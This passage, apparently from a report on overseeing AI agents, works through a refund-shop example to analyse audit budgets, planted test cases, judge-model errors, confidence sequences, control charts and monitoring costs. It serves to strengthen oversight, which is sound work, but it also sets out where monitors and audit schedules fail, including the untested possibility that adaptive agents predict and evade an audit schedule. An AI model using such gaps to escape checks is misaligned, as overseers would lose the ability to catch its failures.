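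Two failures close together had a more lasting effect than two far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at a partner that had failed in the first two games, but only 24% at one that had failed in the first and fifth, the same share as for a partner with no history. A checker of this kind would respond strongly to several failures in one week but might hardly react to an agent that fails occasionally throughout the year, though the total damage could be the same.

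These results come from arithmetic puzzles, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures. Hesitation also lowers scores in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking almost everything, had the lowest score in every scenario, mostly because its agents died while nobody submitted a password. Heavy checking would do less harm with refunds, which can usually wait a few minutes.

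The overseer can keep an automated checker from becoming less strict by giving it no memory of the agent's record. The checker then holds each refund to the same standard, and the overseer decides when to check less. Lijo's test of an AI reviewer is a reason to leave the failure rate out of the checker's instructions too.

### Planted test cases

Planting known failures among the cases under review makes careful reading worthwhile however reliable the agent is. Yin and colleagues call them sentinel tasks. If a share ρ of the cases are planted and the reviewer earns a bonus *b* for catching one, reading every case is worthwhile when

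ρ*b* ≥ $2.

With one planted case in 20, the bonus is $40 whether the agent fails in 1% of refunds or 0.001%. For a hundred cases a week, the overseer would pay about $200 in bonuses. This doubles the cost of the audits but is far below the $20,000 needed to reward correct decisions at a failure rate of 1%.

Planted cases also measure what share of failures the reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers find five failures in 1,000 ordinary audits but catch only half of the planted ones. The agent's failure rate is then probably nearer 1% than 0.5%. Without this correction, the overseer could not tell whether a drop in detected failures meant that the agent was improving or that the reviewers were paying less attention. The same test works for an automated checker.

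Both uses depend on planted cases that look like real ones and are about as hard to spot. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output before the reviewer sees it, which is easy to do on a large scale but may produce unnatural errors. Reusing real failures that someone has already corrected is more realistic, but a reliable agent produces few of them, and after an update its new failures may look different. If reviewers learn to recognise planted cases, they can read those carefully and approve the rest unread.

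Planting cases may do less to keep reviewers alert from one case to the next. The small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that the effect of a visible failure fades after a single correct task. If so, planting one case in 20 would leave attention low most of the time. Yin and colleagues also assume that reviewers are rational and know what their effort achieves. A bonus can't do much for a reviewer who believes they have checked thoroughly, or who lacks the skill to see the fault. Telling reviewers promptly which planted cases they missed would at least correct a mistaken belief that they had checked thoroughly.

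### Rotation and practice

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and building deliberate pauses into the software. Their position paper draws on research into automation and does not test these measures on people who oversee AI agents.

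Anthropic's figures suggest that most dangerous commands would still get through if reviewers were rotated. Even if fatigue caused the entire decline in detection from 17% to 5%, replacing reviewers before they tired would only bring it back to about 17%. Rotation also makes the record harder to interpret, as the stricter second reviewer did at micro1, so an overseer should have the old and new reviewers score some of the same cases.

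Reviewers may also lose the skill to recognise a failure if they no longer do the work themselves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses this as a balance between learning and forgetting. Let *h* be the share of cases that people work through fully, π the AI's failure rate, φ the skill gained from working through a failure, and γ the skill lost on a case they do not work through. Skill holds steady or grows when

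φπ*h* ≥ γ(1 − *h*), that is, when *h* ≥ γ/(φπ + γ).

If seeing one failure increases people's attentiveness ten times as much as leaving one case unexamined reduces it, then to stay attentive they must work through half the cases when the AI fails in 10% of them, and 91% when it fails in 1%. Working through 91% of cases would leave little reason to use an agent.

The result is so extreme because it assumes people learn only from failures. If working through a sound refund taught a tenth as much as a failure, the required share at a failure rate of 1% would be 48%. Adding planted failures to 5% of cases would also reduce the required share, from 91% to about 63%, if they taught as much as real ones. The numbers for learning and forgetting are illustrative, but the direction of the effect matters for a taper, because reviewers need more deliberate practice as the agent improves. The shop could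 have each reviewer decide some refunds every week before seeing the agent's decision.

### Fewer and deeper reviews

Reviewers might pay more attention if they had fewer decisions to make. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most single actions are harmless, so users are right to approve most of them, and they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds. Even so, they evidently engage more with a plan than with repeated requests to run commands.

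When total review time is fixed, many short reviews can find more failures than fewer long ones. In Lijo's model of search, where a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error, a four-minute review catches 55% of failures and an eight-minute review catches 80%. With 400 minutes a week and a failure rate of 1%, a hundred four-minute reviews find 0.55 failures on average, while fifty eight-minute reviews find 0.40. The first minutes of a review are the most productive, so it is better to spread the time over more cases.

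The comparison changes if reviewers need time to understand a case before they can find anything. If that takes two minutes, the hundred short reviews find 0.33 failures a week and the fifty long ones find 0.35. The advantage of fewer, longer reviews grows if reviewers become careless as they see more cases, or if a short review cannot reveal the fault at all, as with the agent that used one fruit fly to represent the whole group.

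An automated check can reduce the number of decisions people must make without reducing the number of actions examined. Cursor, another maker of coding agents, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations. In the refund shop, people could review the cases the judge model flags, mixed with a small random sample and some planted failures. Reviewers should not be able to tell which cases were flagged, or they may read those closely and approve the random sample out of habit.

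## What an audit budget can detect

Even a reviewer who never misses a failure can find only those in the sample. If the shop audits 5% of its 1,000 weekly refunds, it spends $100 on 50 audits. An agent that fails in 1% of refunds has about ten failures a week, and the reviewer finds one every other week on average. An agent that fails in 0.1% has about one failure a week, which is usually outside the sample.

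### How long a rare failure stays hidden

If an agent fails in a share *p* of its tasks, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a failure rate of 0.1% and 50 audits a week, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a given week is 4.9%, so the first sighting takes about 20 weeks on average. Half the time the overseer sees a failure within 14 weeks, but there is a 7% chance of seeing none in a year, during which the agent fails about 52 times.

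The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of clean audits. An agent with failure rate *p* passes *n* audits in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean audits, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 50 audits a week, that takes six weeks and costs $600. A limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean audits, or 60 weeks, and costs $6,000. If reviewers catch only half of the failures they review, each limit takes twice as many audits.

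An agent's failure rate has to be well below the limit for audits to have a good chance of showing that it meets the limit. An agent that fails in 0.05% of refunds, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 audits without a failure. A single failure in the sample raises the requirement to about 4,700 audits, or 95 weeks.

It takes even longer to notice that a rate has changed. Suppose the overseer knows that the failure rate has been 1% and wants a four-in-five chance of noticing that it has doubled, with a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. That takes about 900 audits, or 18 weeks. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 9,000 audits, or three and a half years.

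Whether this matters depends on what a failure costs. An audit costing *c* breaks even when the failure rate is *c*/*F*, where *F* is the cost of an undetected failure. By the rule of three, the overseer needs 3*F*/*c* clean audits to show that the rate is below that level, and those audits cost 3*F*. Showing that an agent no longer needs auditing therefore costs as much as three undetected failures, whatever the price of an audit. For the shop, that is $600. If a failure exposed customers' bank details and cost $200,000, the total would be $600,000, and the overseer would need 300,000 clean audits, more than the number of refunds the shop handles in five years. Random audits can't rule out failures that rare, so the shop would do better to deny the agent access to the bank details.

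### Calibration needs more audits than the failure rate

Wang, whose expiry rule for test results came up earlier, also proves a limit on how well anyone can measure calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy. Let ε be the agent's error rate, *m* the number of cases with known answers, and *L* a limit on how steeply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. If the cases come at random, no method can guarantee a typical error in the estimate much smaller than

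(*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3).

An auditor can get about this close by sorting the cases into confidence bands and comparing confidence with accuracy in each band. Figures from the formula are rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors and a logarithmic gap remains between what Wang proves impossible and what the method achieves.

With *L* = 1, an error rate of 1% and 300 audits, the limit is about 3.2 percentage points. With the same audits, the overseer can estimate the error rate itself with a standard error of only about 0.6 points. To measure calibration to within the error rate ε, the overseer needs about 1/ε² cases, or 10,000 at an error rate of 1% and a million at 0.1%.

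Wang's conclusion that "better models are harder to audit" is true only relative to their error rate. With 300 audits, a tenfold fall in the error rate reduces the detection limit by only about half, from 3.2 points to 1.5. Wang also finds a threshold where the number of audits times the error rate (*m* × ε) is about 1. Well below it, no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate, because the sample probably contains no errors. At 50 audits a week and an error rate of 0.1%, the shop takes 20 weeks to reach the threshold.

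The overseer can lower the limit to about √(ε/*m*), or 0.6 points in the example, by choosing cases at particular confidence levels instead of at random. A judge model cannot replace the human audits. Wang shows that an estimate based only on models' outputs, without known answers, can be wrong by 50 percentage points in the worst case. The proof compares two situations in which the outputs are identical but the accuracy differs. In practice a judge may well recognise many wrong answers, but the overseer needs people to check some cases to know how many.

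Wang also proves that the effort needed to measure calibration grows exponentially with the number of steps in a system, assuming that each step responds smoothly to the one before. Tool calls often do not. An overseer who wants the failure rate of finished refunds can ignore the number of steps, because 300 clean audits support the same conclusion about that rate whether the refunds took three steps or thirty.

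### Spending a fixed budget

Spreading 50 audits evenly over 1,000 refunds wastes many of them on cases whose outcome is hardly in doubt. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the allocation that measures an agent's success rate most precisely. Let *m* now be the predicted chance that a particular task failed, given what the overseer knows before the audit. The uncertainty about the outcome is

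σ = √(*m*(1 − *m*)),

which is highest when failure is as likely as success. The best chance of an audit is proportional to σ, except that it never falls below an audit floor or rises above 100%.

The monitor in the running example flags about 125 refunds a week, of which 6.5% are failures, and leaves 875 unflagged, of which 0.2% are failures. With 50 audits available, the rule gives each flagged refund a 17% chance of an audit and each unflagged one a 3.2% chance, or about 22 audits of flagged refunds and 28 of the rest. This estimates the failure rate as precisely as 94 audits spread evenly across all refunds.

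The best allocation of audits for measuring failures differs from the best one for catching them. Using all 50 audits on flagged refunds would catch 3.3 failures a week on average, compared with 1.5 under the rule, but it would provide no information about the failures the monitor misses.

If some failures cost more than others, the overseer should multiply σ by the cost. A $500 refund then gets ten times the audit chance of a $50 refund that is equally likely to be wrong. But every task should have some chance of an audit. To estimate the total, the overseer counts each audited task as 1/φ tasks, where φ is its chance of an audit, so an audited refund that had a 2% chance counts as 50 refunds. If a kind of refund is never audited, the overseer has to guess its failure rate.

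The overseer has to learn σ from the audits, so Ameur and colleagues start with a random pilot and then apply the rule to the remaining tasks. The benefit depends on how well the predictions separate risky tasks from safe ones. In their simulations, giving every task the same chance of an audit produced a variance only 7.7% above the ideal. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, update the audit chances continuously and also keep them above a floor. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbots, their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the confidence range to ten percentage points, about a fifth fewer than the 1,100 or so needed by the best rival. However, a range of ten points is far too wide for an agent that fails in 1% of tasks.

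### Correcting a judge model with random audits

A judge model can score every refund cheaply, and human audits can correct its mistakes. In the estimator that Ameur and colleagues recommend, a statistical model turns the judge's verdict and facts about the task, such as its length, into a predicted chance of failure *m*. The estimated number of failures is

the sum of *m* over all tasks + the sum of (*y* − *m*)/φ over the audited tasks,

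where *y* is 1 if the reviewer finds a failure and 0 if not. Suppose the predictions for a week's 1,000 refunds add up to ten failures. The shop audits 50 at random, for which the predictions add up to half a failure, but the reviewers find one. The audits have turned up half a failure more than predicted, and each audited refund stands for 20. The correction therefore adds ten, and the estimate becomes 20 failures, or 2%.

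If the judge is accurate, the corrections are small and the estimate is more precise than one based on the audits alone. If the judge is wrong, the estimate is noisier but still right on average. This requires that the overseer draw the audits at random with known probabilities, that the reviewers' findings be correct, and that the prediction for a task not use that task's own audit.

A common shortcut is to measure the judge's error rates once, on a set of hand-checked tasks, and use them to correct its verdicts on every agent. Ameur and colleagues tested this on four agents with partly simulated data. The shortcut's largest average error in estimating an agent's success rate was 24.5 percentage points, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 trials. With random audits of each agent's own work, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

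Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of task is better but needs a lot of data. In another simulation, with 48 kinds of task, 600 hand-checked tasks gave enough data only for kinds that made up 21% of the agent's work, and the typical error was 19 points. With 4,800 hand-checked tasks, the typical error was still nearly 8 points. Randomly auditing 12% of the agent's own tasks reduced it to about 2 points.

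Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. When Ameur and colleagues inferred the success rate from how often three judges agreed, without human labels, the typical error rose from 0.9 points to 3.4 as the judges' errors became more alike. Random human audits of 10% of the tasks kept the error below 1 point throughout.

### When the judge's errors change

The shortcut fails because a judge's accuracy depends on the work it evaluates. Ameur and colleagues illustrate this with AgentRewardBench, a public collection of expert-labelled web agent runs. The table shows how often three of the benchmark's judges classified a successful run as successful.

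| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third, including runs cut off at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

Ameur and colleagues took these figures from an earlier analysis of the benchmark's public outputs, but they did not identify that analysis or rerun it. They note that the figures do not show that length alone causes the fall. The judges erred here by rejecting good work, so the immediate problem for an overseer would be false alarms. An agent that began to take longer tasks would seem to be failing more often even if it were not.

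Other evidence on length is mixed. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges' accuracy was fairly stable for runs below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which covered long texts rather than agents' runs, found that the effect of length varied between datasets. Difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since long tasks are often hard and *AgentJudgeBench* reports that judges become less reliable as tasks get harder.

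A judge's errors can also change when the agent does. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), one GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which agent had produced them. The paper calls such rates noisy. But if an update moved the refund agent from the low end of this range to the high end while its failure rate stayed at 1%, the judge would catch 8.2 failures a week instead of 9.5. The agent would seem to have improved, but only because the judge was missing about 1.8 failures a week instead of 0.5.

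Replacing the judge causes a similar problem. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of 2,904 coding-agent runs and found that some were consistently harsher than others. A new judge can therefore raise or lower the number of alarms even if the agent hasn't changed, so the old and new judges should overlap for a while, as human reviewers should.

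### Looking at the results every week

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid if it is calculated once, at a time fixed in advance. An overseer who recalculates it every week, and relaxes auditing as soon as it looks good, has many chances to be misled by a lucky week. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 records of 3,000 tasks and recalculated the interval after each task. In just 53.5% of the records, every interval contained the true success rate. With their alternative, called a confidence sequence, the figure was 99.5%.

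A confidence sequence works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent fails in 1% of refunds. Each clean audit multiplies the gambler's money by 1/0.99, and a failure loses all of it. If the claim is true, these bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however often the overseer checks the results. After 299 clean audits in a row, the gambler has $20 and the overseer can reject the claim. Ameur and colleagues use smaller bets, so that one failure doesn't lose all the money, and bet both that the rate is lower than claimed and that it is higher. They keep each possible failure rate until the gambler betting against it reaches $20.

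The figure of 299 audits again comes from the rule of three. The rule still holds if the overseer checks the results repeatedly, as long as the count starts with the first audit, but not if the overseer restarts the count after every failure and waits for 300 clean audits in a row. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of refunds will produce such a run after about 1,940 audits on average, or 39 weeks, without having improved.

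The confidence sequences protect against repeated looks, but at the last look they were wider on average than the ordinary intervals, so an overseer who uses them needs more audits to reach the same precision. The bets must also stay smaller than the audit floor, so a low floor delays a conclusion.

The guarantee also requires a stable success rate, and Ameur and colleagues say that it does not hold across agent updates. Suppose the refund agent passes 3,000 audits and then an update raises its failure rate to 5%. A week later, the reviewers have found two or three failures in 50 new audits. The failure rate over the whole record is then only about 0.08%, which still looks excellent. Gao and colleagues also assume that the statistical pattern of tasks and correct labels does not change.

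The overseer can start a new count after each update, but frequent updates then limit how low a failure rate the audits can establish. If updates came every seven weeks, about as often as Zara's on average, the shop would complete 350 audits between updates. Even if those audits found no failures, the shop could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 0.9%. It would have to audit more than 400 refunds a week to establish that the rate was below 0.1% before the next update.

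### Control charts

A control chart shows only whether this week looks unlike earlier ones, so it has a narrower use than a confidence interval. The overseer records a number each week, calculates its average and standard deviation over a reference period, and investigates when a new value falls outside set limits, often three standard deviations from the average.

The shop could chart the number of refunds the monitor flags each week. The average is 125 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the upper limit is about 156. If the failure rate jumped from 1% to 5%, the average would rise to 153, and the chart would raise an alarm in a little over a third of weeks. A chart of the failures found in 50 random audits, with an alarm at three or more, would raise one in 46% of weeks, but it would also give more false alarms. The chart of flagged refunds requires no additional audits, but a seasonal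 change in the kinds of refund could also set it off.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tests control charts on groups of agents that learn from each other. In the simulation, five agents answered 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. The researchers compared the agents' answers over time and summarised the group's state as a single number. Limits based on an early period raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 observations removed most of these false alarms. But moving limits can also adjust to a harmful change if it is slow enough. Random audits against a written standard avoid this problem because the standard does not change.

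### Where to check within a task

Long tasks raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since an error at step 3 can spoil everything up to step 16. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. After finding a bad result, they usually went back through the steps to the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The paper's model places checkpoints to minimise total expected time. It works backwards from the last step, comparing the time each check takes with the inspection and repeated work it is likely to save.

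When errors are fairly rare, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

√(2*c*/(*e*(*d* + *r*))),

where *c* is the time a check takes, *e* is the chance that a step goes wrong, and *d* and *r* are the times needed to inspect and redo one step. This has the same form as the formula for the interval between reviews. If a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing it takes 10, a 9% error rate calls for a check about every four steps. At 0.1%, the interval is 37 steps, so a 12-step task needs only a check at the end.

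Zhou and colleagues tested the model's checkpoints with 48 people who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but they made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

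The comparison used only runs that contained an error, so it overstates the average saving. At the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks on those runs only add time. For a refund agent that fails in 1% of tasks, checks partway through each task would slow nearly every refund. A check just before an irreversible step, such as sending a large payment, may still be worthwhile because an error there would do more harm than the time lost redoing the work. The model includes only time, and Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks on high-stakes actions to future work.

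Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, place checks among several cooperating agents. They give each message or result a weight:

rounds since its author's last audit × (1 + the number of later results that depend on it).

For example, suppose an agent last audited four rounds ago looks up the returns policy, and three later results depend on its answer. That answer has a weight of 16. A final message that nothing depends on, from an agent audited in the last round, has a weight of 1. The scheduler repeatedly picks the check that most reduces the total weight of unchecked material reaching later work. If the auditor, itself an AI model, finds a problem, the system redoes only the affected part.

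Wang and colleagues made 20% of the agents give corrupted information. On a set of coordination problems, this reduced the average score from 0.816 to 0.441, and BRA-Audit raised it back to 0.821. The audited runs used 54,500 tokens on average, about twice as many as runs with neither corruption nor audits. The main token saving they report, 17.2% to 40.6%, is relative to the two methods they tested that used the most tokens, both of which scored higher than BRA-Audit on these problems.

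Comparing BRA-Audit with random checks isolates the benefit of choosing which candidates to check. With checks on 40% of the candidates, BRA-Audit scored 0.860 on reasoning questions and 0.902 on a research task, while random checks scored 0.820 and 0.821. The difference on the reasoning questions is six questions out of 150. More checking also raised the false alarm rate on uncorrupted runs, from zero when the auditor checked 20% of candidates to about 5% at 40% and 12% to 16% when it checked all of them. The corrupted agents did not adapt to the audits, so the experiment does not test whether adaptive agents could predict and evade a schedule that favours agents that have gone a long time without an audit.

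### What monitoring costs

Automated judging is much faster than human review. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which an AI judge that examined agents' steps agreed with experts about 90% of the time and cut evaluation time from 86 hours to two. But 90% agreement is a low standard for a reliable agent. If the refund agent fails in 1% of tasks, a judge that approved everything would agree with the experts 99% of the time.

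At the earlier price of about $3 per thousand checks, monitoring ten actions in each of the shop's 1,000 weekly refunds costs $30, while auditing the flagged refunds costs $250. The computing bill matters more to firms that handle far more traffic. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, a July 2026 commentary by Srikumar and Nguyen, reports that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers, which screen model outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. The company now runs the heavier analysis only on what a light check flags. For example, if the light check adds 0.5% overhead and flags 2% of the traffic, the total is 0.5% + 2% × 23%, or just under 1%.

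Each layer of checking misses some failures. If the light check flags 90% of failures and the expensive check catches 80% of those flagged, together they catch 72% of all failures. The light check should therefore flag generously, because the runs it clears get no further check. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a small judge model on 292 web-agent runs. The model separated successes from failures about as well as some much larger models. But when it was set to match a stronger judge, so that about 82% of the runs it called successful really were, it recognised only 29.3% of the successes. Used as a first layer at that setting, it would send most successful runs to the expensive check and still clear some failures.

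In the same tests, all the judges, whatever their size, were good at recognising agents that repeated themselves, but none was good at recognising unintended side effects, although only 19 runs had any. An overseer worried about side effects, such as an agent changing a customer's address while processing a refund, may do better with a simple program that compares the records before and after the run.

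Giving the judge more to read also has limited value. In *StepShield* (2026), a judge caught 58% of violations when it saw only the current step, 62% when it also saw the previous five, and 60% when it saw the whole history. Each check took 510 milliseconds with the current step alone and 850 with the full history.

Storage is a further cost. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not affordably keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and they suggest logging more selectively and reserving the heaviest monitoring for high-stakes work. They point to computer networks, where engineers may record one packet in a thousand. At that rate, the shop would have a record of about one refund a week, too few for random audits of finished work. It could instead keep every log until it has chosen which of the week's refunds to audit, then delete most of the rest once the period for customer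 complaints has passed.
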